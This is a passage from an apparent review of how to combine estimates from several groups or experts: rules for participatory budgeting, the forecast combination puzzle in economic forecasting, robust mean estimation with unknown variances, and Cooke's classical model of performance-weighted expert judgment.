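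Delegation shows a similar pattern but starts out worse. By the rough formula, it does better than the mean once β exceeds about 1.4 with three groups or about 2.4 with nine. An agency with many groups of similar expertise therefore has little reason to delegate.

### When the best projects are the cheapest

Ge and colleagues report higher totals when costs fall as value rises, as expected, since the budget then buys more of the best projects. This version is a weak test of the rules because the agency knows every cost exactly and the cheapest projects are the best ones. If it ignored all the groups' estimates and bought the cheapest projects until the money ran out, it would fund the 21 best and get the maximum total of 420.

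They also considered costs proportional to value, but didn't pursue this case. Every unit of money then buys the same value, so any selection that uses up the budget is worth close to the maximum of 232, and the rules' results hardly differ.

Ranking by points, known as the Borda count, does badly with the falling costs. Each group ranks the thirty projects by value per unit of cost and gives 29 points to the first, 28 to the second, and so on down to 0. A project's score is the sum of its points. This limits the damage from a wild estimate, because no group can move a project's score by more than 29. With equal costs the Borda count does well, beating even the mean. With falling costs and three groups, its totals range from 404 to 417, below those of all five rules and below the 420 that an agency could get by ignoring the groups.

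In a small example from Ge and colleagues, scoring projects by rank leads to a poor choice even though nobody makes any errors. Three projects are worth 10, 2 and 1 and cost 0.1, 1 and 0.9, and the budget is 1. The best choice is to fund the projects worth 10 and 1, for a total of 11. The first project is worth 100 per unit of cost and the second only 2, but because every group ranks them first and second, they get 2 points and 1 point. The third gets 0. The knapsack calculation multiplies each project's points by its cost, which gives 0.2, 1 and 0, so it funds only the project worth 2.

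This fault lies more in how the points enter the knapsack calculation than in ranking itself. If the agency went down the ranking and funded each project it could still afford, it would fund the project worth 10, skip the one worth 2, and fund the one worth 1, for the full value of 11.

When Ge and colleagues quadrupled the perception errors for three groups, the Borda count lost less than the other rules did in the version with equal costs. In the version with falling costs, it rose from near the bottom to beat the mean when expertise was widely spread. Minimum-variance weighting and delegation remained the best rules in both versions.

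Yes-or-no voting did far worse. With three groups and equal costs, its totals were between 245 and 269, not much above the 232.5 of a random choice. In the simulation, a group votes for every project it thinks is worth more than zero. All the projects are worth at least 1, so nearly all of them get every vote, and voting doesn't distinguish good projects from mediocre ones. A higher threshold would help a great deal. If groups made no errors and voted only for projects worth more than 15.5, they would pick exactly the fifteen best.

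### Tighter budgets favour ranking

Böttcher and Klingebiel (*Organization Science*, 2025) used a similar model but reached a different conclusion, recommending ranking by points in most situations. In their model, three judges chose 10 or 30 projects out of 100, all with the same cost and with true qualities between −5 and 5. They compared ranking, averaging, yes-or-no voting, delegation and a single central judge. Ranking did best when β was below about 2, and delegation without mistakes did best above that.

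The simulation did not include minimum-variance weighting, but this would not have changed the result for judges with identical expertise (β = 0), because the method is then the same as the mean, and ranking beat the mean. With ten projects to choose, ranking included the best project in 63 per cent of runs and averaging in 58 per cent.

This happens even though the mean is then the most precise weighted average for every project. The problem arises when projects that the judges know well are compared with projects that they don't. The mean of three central judges is exact for a project of type 5, but has a standard deviation of 2.9 for a project of type 0 or 10. The ten highest averages out of 100 will therefore include many projects that the judges know little about and happen to overrate.

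Suppose a project of type 10 has an average estimate of 8. No project is worth more than 5, so the judges have overrated it. Given how unreliable the estimate is and how good projects usually are, its quality is probably about 4. A project of type 5 with an exact estimate of 4.5 is a better choice, but averaging ranks it second. Minimum-variance weighting has the same weakness because it finds the best weights within each project but doesn't correct for differences in reliability between projects. An agency that knows the perception errors well enough to weight the groups could also pull unreliable values towards the average for all projects.

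This correction makes little difference in the thirty-project simulation with equal costs because the budget covers half the projects. The cutoff for funding therefore lies in the middle of the range of values, and pulling an estimate towards the middle can't move it across the cutoff. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the budget at half the number of projects throughout. A funder that can afford only one proposal in ten should worry about unreliable high estimates, and minimum-variance weighting may no longer rank first.

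Böttcher and Klingebiel's own example of ranking beating averaging also suggests that the median would have been a strong competitor. Three judges with expertise 5 assess three projects:

| True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 | −11.7 | 4.4 | −0.07 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 5.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 | −0.13 | 2 |

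One judge's estimate of −11.7 makes the best project lose under averaging. Ranking gets the order right, but so does the median, which gives 4.4, 2.0 and −1.8. The example shows the value of limiting the influence of wild estimates, which an agency can do without discarding the numbers.

Averaging overtook ranking once there were more than about ten judges, because wild estimates tend to cancel in a large group while the extra detail in numerical estimates remains useful. Böttcher and Klingebiel also tested how many people each rule needs to match three specialists who each judge the right projects, whatever the spread of expertise. Ranking needed about 13 people, averaging about 15 and yes-or-no voting at least 45.

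When they moved the projects further from the judges' expertise, to types between 5 and 15, ranking stayed ahead of perfect delegation up to a β of about 5. A company entering an unfamiliar market might be in this position. Ge and colleagues' simulation doesn't cover this case, because the centre of the groups' expertise always matches the centre of the project types.

Böttcher and Klingebiel also argue that ranking leaves little room for strategic behaviour because judges can't inflate a favourite's value, but judges can still lower a rival's rank. If a judge's two favourites out of 100 projects are competing for the last place in the budget, the judge can rank one first and the other last instead of second. The lower-ranked project then loses 98 points, which is a large penalty when only three people are ranking.

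### When the agency misjudges expertise

Minimum-variance weighting and delegation both depend on knowing which groups are expert. Ge and colleagues tested what happens when the agency gets this wrong. They used three groups and set the probability r of a mistake to 0, 0.5 and 1.

Under delegation, a mistake means that the agency gives the project to a group picked at random, which may still turn out to be the right one. When r is 0.5, the right group judges two thirds of the projects. Under minimum-variance weighting, a mistake means that the agency uses the plain mean instead of the weights. (The caption to their plot says that the rule becomes the mean when r is 0, but the main text correctly says r = 1.)

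Both rules performed worse as r increased, but delegation declined much more. Ge and colleagues conclude that minimum-variance weighting does at least as well as the mean even when nobody can identify the experts accurately.

The test assumes that conclusion, so it can't support it. An agency falls back on the mean when it knows that it can't tell who the experts are. If it is mistaken about them without realising it, it will use the wrong weights, which can be much worse than equal ones. For project C, which five groups valued at 8, 9, 10, 12 and 41, minimum-variance weighting gave 10.13. If the agency had swapped the perception errors of the third group (1) and the fifth (20), it would have given 64 per cent of the weight to the fifth group, the worst judge. The combined value would have been 29.9, far above the plain mean of 16.

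A fairer test would make the same kind of mistake under both rules. In the earlier example of groups at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 judging a project of type 6, the mean has a variance of 1.8. Minimum-variance weighting has a variance of 0.44 if the weights are right, but 3.56 on average if the agency hands out the same five weights at random. Delegation has a variance of 1 if the agency picks one of the two best groups, and 9 on average if it picks a group at random. Mixing the right and wrong cases shows how often the agency can afford to be wrong:

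- Minimum-variance weighting has a lower average variance than the mean if r is below about 0.44.
- Delegation has a lower average variance than the mean only if r is below 0.1.

So minimum-variance weighting does tolerate mistakes better than delegation, as Ge and colleagues say, but it can still perform worse than the mean.

Their test also assumes that the agency always knows each project's type. In practice the type may be as uncertain as the groups' expertise. A wind farm might reach the agency as a job-creation scheme. If the agency mistook the type 6 project for type 2, it would give 92 per cent of the weight to the groups at 1 and 3. The standard deviation of the combined value would be 2.7, twice that of the plain mean, even though the agency knew every group's expertise exactly.

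The simulation also leaves out bias, shared errors and dishonest reports. A bias that adds the same amount to every project's estimated value is harmless when all costs are equal, but otherwise it favours cheap projects because it raises their estimated value per unit of cost the most. Shared errors would make additional groups less useful than they are in the simulation.

Dishonesty is a more serious problem for the winning rule. With three groups at 5/3, 5 and 25/3, the group nearest a project of type 2 gets about 98 per cent of the weight, so almost all of any exaggeration by that group would carry through to the combined value, compared with a third under the mean.

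### Ballots without values

The simulation requires every group to estimate the value of every project, whereas most participatory budgets only ask residents which projects they support. Rey and Endriss (2023), in *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives*, asked whether the rules used with such ballots can also be seen as ways of finding a true best set of projects. Some projects do succeed or fail. The paper's examples, from a 2019 vote in Toulouse, include whether residents will use new compost bins and whether a speed camera will reduce accidents.

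They assume there is one best affordable set, and that a *noise model* gives the probability of each possible ballot once that set is fixed. In a simple noise model from Rey and Endriss's shorter 2025 paper with the same title, a voter approves each project in the best set with probability 0.6 and every other project with probability 0.3. A rule is a *maximum likelihood estimator* for a noise model if it always picks the set under which the observed ballots are most probable.

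If the groups' errors are independent, unbiased and normal with known standard deviations, minimum-variance weighting gives the project value that makes their estimates most probable. If the standard deviations are also equal, the plain mean gives the same value.

Nobody knows how residents form their votes, so Rey and Endriss asked only whether *any* noise model would make a given rule a maximum likelihood estimator. They examined eleven rules, including the greedy rule, the most common in practice, which funds projects in order of votes and skips any that no longer fit the budget. An example with two districts and a budget of 4 shows that no noise model makes the greedy rule a maximum likelihood estimator.

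| Project | Cost | Votes in district 1 | Votes in district 2 | Votes in both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

In district 1, the greedy rule funds project 1, skips project 3 because too little money remains, and then funds project 2. In district 2, it funds the same two projects in the opposite order. But if the districts pool their votes, project 3 ranks first, and funding it leaves too little money for either of the others.

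A maximum likelihood estimator can't behave like this. If the same set maximises the probability of the ballots in district 1 and of those in district 2, it must also maximise the probability of all the ballots together, because that probability is the product of the other two.

The Method of Equal Shares and the Sequential Phragmén rule fail for the same reason. The first gives every voter an equal share of the budget to spend on projects they support. The second pays voters gradually and funds a project once its supporters can afford it. Both were designed to treat groups of voters fairly, and the greedy rule was designed to fund popular projects, rather than to find a true best set.

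The greedy rule passes if all projects cost the same, which real projects rarely do, and the best set uses the whole budget. In the noise model that Rey and Endriss found for this case, a ballot's probability doubles with each additional project it includes from the best set. In other words, voters approve each project in the best set with probability 2/3 and every other project with probability 1/2.

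Two rules pass without any such restrictions. One calculates, for each voter, the share of spending that would go to projects the voter approved, then picks the set of projects with the largest product of these shares. The other does the same with the share of projects instead of the share of spending. Neither would suit many cities, because both can leave most of the budget unspent. If two voters agree on one project and disagree about all the rest, these rules fund only the project they agree on.

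A rule that fails this test could still come close to the best set most of the time. The simulations measured how much value each rule obtained, whereas Rey and Endriss asked whether a rule is ever the *best* way to interpret the ballots, a standard they suggest may be too demanding. In the 2025 paper they add that for political decisions, the search for a true best set should supplement the usual concern with voters' preferences, not replace it.

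In *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020) analyse the ballot already mentioned, on which each voter picks a set of projects that fits the budget. They show that voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences if they judge a result only by how far its spending on each project differs from their ideal. Voters who add up the value of the funded projects are only partly protected from this incentive to misreport. According to Rey and Endriss, the method can be interpreted as a maximum likelihood estimator, but only when the city can fund part of a project.

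Even when it succeeds, this approach doesn't help an agency weight by expertise. Rey and Endriss assume that all voters are equally accurate, though they note that residents of a district may judge its projects better than people who live elsewhere. To give local votes the right extra weight, a city would have to know how much more accurate they are, which it can't learn from an approval ballot.

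## Economic forecasters: weights that must be estimated from past errors

Economic forecasters find out within months how accurate they were, whereas voters in an approval ballot never learn who was right. If several forecasters predict inflation every quarter, anyone can use their past errors to measure how precise each has been and calculate weights. Forecasting panels are therefore the best-documented test of whether minimum-variance weighting still beats equal weighting when the perception errors have to be estimated.

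### The airline forecasts of 1953

The research began with two statistical models that predicted how many miles the world's airline passengers would fly each month. According to Clements (2017), Barnard showed in 1963 that the simple average of the two forecasts had a smaller error variance than either forecast alone. In a 1969 article, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), Bates and Granger replaced the simple average with a weighted one, basing the weights on each model's past errors. They compared several ways to set the weights and concluded that a combined forecast can have a lower mean squared error than either original forecast.

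In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint two models' monthly forecast errors for 1953. The mean squared error was 196 for the first model (exponential smoothing), 188 for the second (Box-Jenkins) and 150 for the average of their forecasts. The average's mean squared error would have been about 96 if the two models' errors had been independent, but they had a correlation of 0.56.

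The best fixed weights for the year, chosen with hindsight, were 0.475 and 0.525, and they would have lowered the mean squared error only from 149.98 to 149.87.

Forecasters must choose the weights without hindsight. Suppose a forecaster had estimated them from the errors of January to June and then used them from July to December.

| Rule | Weight on exponential smoothing | Weight on Box-Jenkins | Mean squared error, July to December |
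|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 94 |
| Minimum variance, ignoring the correlation | 0.64 | 0.36 | 119 |
| Delegation to the better model so far | 1 | 0 | 228 |
| Minimum variance, using the correlation | 1.26 | −0.26 | 349 |

Exponential smoothing did better in the first half of the year, with a mean squared error of 164 against the other model's 289. It did much worse in the second half, with 228 against 86. The correlation between the two models' errors also fell, from 0.85 to 0.22. The more a rule relied on the first six months, the worse it did in the next six. This is a single short series, and a year in which the models kept their ranking would have favoured the estimated weights.

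*Forecast combinations* lists five procedures that Bates and Granger suggested for estimating weights. The simplest weights each forecaster in inverse proportion to the sum of their squared errors over the most recent ν periods. Others blend the new weights with the previous ones, or give old errors less influence than recent ones. These adjustments help the weights track changes in a forecaster's accuracy, but they also leave fewer errors to estimate from, so the weights become noisier.

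Two of the five procedures also estimate the correlations. Bates and Granger suspected that these estimates would be poor in practice. Newbold and Granger (1974) and Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested this on many more series and found that combinations that ignored the correlations did better.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Minimum-variance weighting can't do worse than the simple average if the weights are right, but it often does when they are estimated. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after repeatedly seeing simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. Simple combinations still did well in the M4 forecasting competition, whose results appeared in 2020. An equal-weight combination came third for yearly data, and the median of four simple models came sixth among the methods for single-number forecasts.

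The main explanation, given by Smith and Wallis (2009) and summarised in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), is that estimating the weights adds uncertainty. If the ideal weights are close to equal, using them improves accuracy only slightly over the average, and errors in the estimated weights can easily reduce accuracy by more than that.

For the earlier pair with perception errors of 1 and 1.2, if the errors are independent and normal, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.590 with the ideal weights and 0.610 with equal weights. Knowing the perception errors exactly therefore reduces the variance by only 0.020.

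Now suppose that an agency has to estimate the weight from n past errors of each forecaster. It takes the average squared error of each, s₁² and s₂², and gives the better forecaster the weight

ŵ = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²).

If the ideal weight is w*, the average variance of the combined forecast is

0.590 + 2.44 × (average of (ŵ − w*)²),

where 2.44 is the sum of the two forecasters' variances. With ten past errors each, ŵ typically misses w* by about 0.15, which adds 0.053 to the variance. The agency has paid 0.053 to gain 0.020. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths of record, and for a pair of forecasters with perception errors of 1 and 2.

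| Past errors per forecaster | Average variance, perception errors 1 and 1.2 | Average variance, perception errors 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Perception errors known | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Equal weighting | 0.61 | 1.25 |

When the forecasters are nearly equal in precision, estimated weights need about 28 past errors from each, or seven years of quarterly forecasts, to match the simple average. When one forecaster is twice as precise as the other, two past errors from each are enough, because the range of weights that beats the simple average is so wide that even a poor estimate usually falls inside it. The puzzle therefore arises mostly in panels of similar forecasters, and professional economists who read the same statistics are likely to be similar.

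Large panels make estimation harder, especially if the agency also estimates the correlations. Suppose N forecasters have a shared record of n periods, with normal errors that are independent from one period to the next. Estimating the full set of weights then multiplies the lowest possible variance by an average of

(n − 1) / (n − N).

With 20 forecasters and 60 quarters of past errors, the factor is 59/40, so the variance is 48 per cent higher than with the ideal weights. With 30 quarters, it is 2.9 times as high as with the ideal weights. If the 20 forecasters are equally precise and equally correlated, the simple average is the ideal combination and can be calculated without any past errors.

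An agency can also move only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones, which statisticians call shrinkage. For the forecasters with perception errors of 1 and 1.2 and ten past errors each, moving a quarter of the way gives an average variance of about 0.605, slightly better than equal weighting. If the forecasters differ more, with perception errors of 1 and 2, moving a quarter of the way gives 1.07, compared with 0.86 for using the estimated weights in full.

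Estimation error may not be the whole explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that economies change, so weights that suited the past no longer suit the present. This happened to the airline forecasts within a year. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) examines how economists test one combination against another. Both combinations usually contain the same forecasting models, which are themselves estimated from limited data. The resulting variability can hide even large differences due to the weights. This would explain why tests so rarely find that sophisticated weights are better, but not why the simple average often performs better.

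### The European Central Bank's forecasters

In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried to beat the simple average of forecasts from the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1999. They combined forecasts of GDP growth, unemployment and inflation using schemes that included trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, shrinkage, and principal components, which condense many forecasts into a few common patterns. They simulated combining the forecasts at the time, and scored each scheme on outcomes it had not used to set its weights.

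Few of the schemes beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. But anyone who tries many schemes is likely to find one that looks good by luck. If twenty useless schemes each have a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Genre and colleagues therefore used White's reality check to test whether the best scheme did better than luck alone would explain, given how many they had tried. They concluded that nobody should assume the improvements would last.

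In the earlier working paper, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010) reported that the improvement for inflation appeared significant even after allowing for the number of schemes tried. This one encouraging result was weaker in the journal article.

Simple limits on the weights may make optimal weighting work better. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* also uses the European survey, and finds that optimal weights work well for GDP and inflation, even with many forecasters, as long as every weight is positive and they sum to one. These limits act as a form of shrinkage. In the airline example, they would have changed the weights from 1.26 and −0.26 to 1 and 0, and cut the mean squared error from 349 to 228, still far above the 94 from equal weighting.

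Trimming and winsorising need no track record, so they avoid the problem of estimating weights from past errors. Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, found that the two methods performed about equally well. Both were slightly more accurate than the mean on the data sets they studied, with less risk of a large error. They suggest trimming 10 to 30 per cent of the forecasts or winsorising 15 to 45 per cent, and doing more of either when the forecasters disagree more. The gains are modest, but the methods take almost no extra work, and an agency whose budget depends on one round of estimates may care more about avoiding a large error than about average accuracy.

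*Forecast combinations* cites one comparison that favours the mean over the median, another that favours the median and a third that found no significant difference.

### Correcting the average instead of reweighting it

Recent work suggests that the simple average can be improved, though not mainly by finding better weights. Liu and Vasnev point out that the average of the two airline forecasts had a correlation of about 0.54 between successive monthly errors. From May to December 1953, the average was too high every month.

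They correct each new forecast by half of the previous error. In June the average was 19.5 too high, so they lower the July forecast by 9.75, which changes it from 7 too high to 2.75 too low. Over the year, the correction reduces the mean squared error by 31 per cent, from 150 to 103, whereas averaging the two models had reduced the better model's error by only 20 per cent.

Liu and Vasnev then tested the idea on forecasts of unemployment, GDP, industrial production and consumer prices from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Adding about half of the last known error to the average forecast often improved it materially. The benefit fell quickly as that error became older, and had largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. The correction also made the estimated optimal weights competitive, where before they had performed poorly. Part of the puzzle may therefore come from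 estimating weights as if each period's errors were independent of the last.

No choice of positive weights can remove an error that all the forecasters share, but a record of the average's past errors can reveal it. The correction also requires the agency to estimate only one number, or none if it fixes that number at one half. In Liu and Vasnev's simulations, both corrections did harm when errors suddenly stopped persisting, but the fixed correction raised the mean squared error by 11 per cent and the estimated one by 21 per cent.

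*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports a more favourable result for weighting. It combines three forecasting algorithms and compares equal weights with weights proportional to the inverse of recent error. The inverse-error weights had a lower mean error and cut the worst case from 9.7 to 2.8 per cent. They were close to equal in nearly all the data and differed only where one algorithm was clearly better, as for Hungary and Germany. Using a shorter record made the weights noisier and did not help to identify such cases. This fits the two-forecaster example, in which weighting helps when the difference in precision is large enough to detect.

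### One estimate per group and no track record

The agency that values project C may have only the estimates 8, 9, 10, 12 and 41, and it can't estimate five perception errors from these figures. *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation* (Han, Shetty and Shkrob, 2026) explains that with N estimates there are N + 1 unknowns: the true value and each group's perception error. The usual method of choosing the values that make the data most probable breaks down, because it can set any one group's perception error to zero and take that group's estimate as the true value, which makes the fit look infinitely good.

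Theorists have nevertheless worked out how accurate a combined estimate can be when nobody knows which groups are precise, assuming independent normal errors around a common true value. *On Mean Estimation for Heteroscedastic Random Variables* (Devroye, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2020) starts with the mean and the median, which can be calculated without knowing the perception errors. One very imprecise group can ruin the mean but hardly affects the median. Suppose 100 groups have perception errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The mean has a standard deviation of 5.8, and the median typically misses by about 3. If the perception errors were known, minimum-variance weighting would have a standard deviation of 0.78. Louati also shows that the median's error is never more than a constant factor larger than the mean's, whatever the perception errors, while the mean's error can be any number of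 times larger than the median's.

The median still makes poor use of the most precise estimates. Another approach is to look for where estimates cluster, since those from precise groups should be close to the true value and to one another. The simplest version slides a window of fixed width along the scale and picks the position that contains the most estimates. But nobody knows how wide the window should be, and when all groups are equally precise, the method is much less accurate than the mean or the median.

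Compton and Valiant (2023), in *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances*, improve on this by checking whether the estimates are balanced within the window as well as crowded. If the window is centred on the true value, its two halves should hold about the same number of estimates. Moving it slightly to the left should leave clearly more estimates in the right half, and moving it slightly to the right should leave clearly more in the left half. Where estimates are spread evenly, the halves would stay balanced after the move. The algorithm repeats this test for many window widths. Each success gives a range that very probably contains the true value, and the final estimate comes from the overlap of these ranges.

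To measure how well this works, Compton and Valiant suppose that m of the N estimates have a perception error of at most 1, and that the rest may be arbitrarily bad. Nobody knows which are which. Their algorithm's error is at most about

- (N/m⁴)^(1/6) if m is at least N^(1/4),
- (N/m⁴)^(1/2) if m is smaller, but still larger than a multiple of log N.

These limits omit constants and slowly growing logarithmic factors. Apart from those, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The next table gives the approximate error for 10,000 estimates.

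| Precise estimates among 10,000 | Perception errors known | Compton and Valiant | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no limit | no limit |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | no limit |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The median fails in the first row because the 9,900 bad estimates rarely split evenly around the true value. One side often has over 100 more of them than the other, which puts the median outside the cluster of precise estimates.

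*Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) describes this version of the problem as essentially resolved for a single quantity. In later work seeking a simpler method, Han and colleagues treat the estimates as if they all came from one distribution, a blend of bell curves with the same centre and different widths, and find the centre and blend that together make the data most probable. This matches the accuracy of Compton and Valiant's algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, and adapts to the number of precise estimates. The theory requires limits on how small and how large the perception errors can be, but the method worked well without them in their experiments. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that such methods are still understood mainly for estimating one quantity at a time.

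These results are little help to an agency with five groups, because the guarantees apply to large numbers of estimates. In a small panel, estimates can easily be close together by chance. Suppose three equally precise groups each have a perception error of 1, and the agency averages the two closest estimates. The result has a variance of 0.64, which is nearly double the 0.33 for the mean of all three and also higher than the 0.45 for the median.

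Searching for clusters is also easy to exploit. Two groups that agree to report the same figure form the tightest possible cluster, whatever figure they choose. The theorems assume independent errors, which rules this out. In a panel of five, two colluding groups can shift the median, but only within the range of the other three estimates.

Compton and Valiant prove a more useful result for groups that each estimate two quantities. If each group is equally precise on both and the errors are independent, an algorithm can do nearly as well as if it knew all the perception errors, except that it loses the benefit of the single most precise group. A group that is far from the others on the first quantity is probably imprecise, so the agency can give its estimate of the second less weight. This again requires many groups. In a participatory budget, the two projects would also have to be about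 the same subject, since a group that judges wind farms well may know nothing about playgrounds.

### When nobody learns the true value

Economic forecasters get a new error to learn from every month or quarter, but an agency that values projects seldom does. It can compare the groups' estimates of a wind farm's output with the metered output a few years later, but it cannot measure the true value of a playground or a street festival. Without true values, it cannot estimate weights from past errors or correct the average.

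Even when projects can be measured, an agency builds up a record of errors slowly. In Ge and colleagues' model, perception errors depend on the subject, so the agency would need a separate record for energy, transport and so on. If it funds three energy projects a year and measures all of them, collecting 28 errors takes more than nine years. By then the groups will probably have different members.

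The record would also be skewed, because the agency observes outcomes only for the projects it funded. It chose those projects for their high combined estimates, some of which were high because the groups overrated the project. The groups would therefore look too optimistic on funded projects even if their estimates of all proposals were unbiased. If the agency lowered its future estimates to correct for this, the correction would be right only for the projects it is likely to select.

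If an agency can't wait to see how its projects turn out before judging which groups estimate well, it needs to measure each group's errors another way, such as with test questions whose answers it already knows.

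## Expert panels tested on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a test of this kind at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. In his method, called the classical model, experts first answer test questions, usually 10 to 15. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Each expert's score determines how much weight their estimates get on the real questions, whose true answers may never be known.

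Scientists used the classical model to assess the volcano on Montserrat during its long eruption, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) also lists eight studies of grant effectiveness for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity. Judging what a grant will achieve is similar to valuing a project.

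### Scoring three groups

Experts answer each question with three numbers. They think the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first, a 50 per cent chance of being below the second and a 95 per cent chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.

Suppose three groups answer ten test questions about past energy projects. One question is how many gigawatt-hours of electricity a wind farm produced in its first year. All three groups give 60 as their middle value, but one is careful, one overconfident and one vague.

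The *calibration* score measures whether the true answers fall into the intervals as often as they should. With ten questions, the expected numbers are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. If the actual numbers are n₁ to n₄, the analyst calculates

r = 2 × [n₁ ln(n₁/0.5) + n₂ ln(n₂/4.5) + n₃ ln(n₃/4.5) + n₄ ln(n₄/0.5)],

counting a term as zero when its n is zero. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an r at least this large, which comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For the careful group, the true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times into the four intervals. This gives an r of 1.50 and a score of 0.68. The overconfident group's ranges miss the true answer five times out of ten, so its r is 10.6 and its score only 0.014.

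The *information* score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every group's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. For the wind farm, this gives 0 to 120. If an expert's four intervals have probabilities p_k and take up shares s_k of this scale, the information is

p₁ ln(p₁/s₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/s₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/s₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/s₄),

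averaged over all the questions. The table assumes that each group's average equals its information on the wind farm.

| Group | Numbers given for the wind farm | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30, 60, 90 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.251 | 0.879 | 0.962 |
| Overconfident | 54, 60, 66 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0 |
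| Vague | 10, 60, 110 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.038 |

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries the possible values, scores each resulting combination on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination scores highest.

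The weights then apply to the experts' whole probability distributions, not to their middle values. The median of the combined distribution can serve as the project's value. Suppose the five groups that valued project C at 8, 9, 10, 12 and 41 had given narrow ranges that don't overlap. The median of the combined distribution would then be 10 with equal weights, the same as the median of the five estimates, and their weighted median if the weights were unequal.

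### How the weights differ from 1/σ²

Like minimum-variance weighting, the classical model is meant to give better judges more influence, but it scores experts on how well they know their own uncertainty, not on how far their estimates are from the true value. An expert whose estimates are often far from the truth can still have an excellent calibration score if the ranges they give are wide enough to reflect that. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reject scoring by distance because test questions often have different units, and an error in bacteria can't sensibly be added to an error in micrograms per litre.

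If two groups have perception errors of 1 and 2 and both state their uncertainty correctly, minimum-variance weighting gives the first group four times the weight of the second. In the classical model, only the information score reliably distinguishes them, and it changes slowly with the width of a group's stated range. Halving the careful group's range would raise its information score from 0.37 to 0.95, a factor of about 2.6.

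Calibration scores vary much more between experts. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Some of this variation is luck. Perfectly calibrated experts' scores are spread about evenly between 0 and 1, so if we compare two such experts, one will score at least four times as high as the other about a quarter of the time.

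Because of these large differences and the cut-off, the classical model often comes close to delegating the estimate to one or two experts. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best-scoring combination gave all the weight to the best expert. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions before estimating patients' risk of death. Two surgical residents received 93 per cent of the weight, and in every case the combined risk estimate was lower than it was with equal weights.

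### Performance weights against equal weights

The 33 studies date from 2006 to March 2015, and each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in all but one, with a combined score (calibration times information) typically 3.4 times as high. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons of this kind for doing so, and for judging the result by the same formula that the method uses to set weights.

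Colson and Cooke dealt with the first objection by cross-validation, calculating the weights from 80 per cent of the test questions and scoring the combinations on the other 20 per cent. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to pick the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. The typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.44. The eight grant studies had only four to seven experts each, but performance weighting did better in all of them, typically by a factor of 1.5.

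Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 42 of them, by a typical factor of 1.63. The advantage came from narrower ranges, because calibration was slightly worse than with equal weights (0.43 against 0.54). The factor was about 2 when a single expert received all the weight and 1.4 otherwise.

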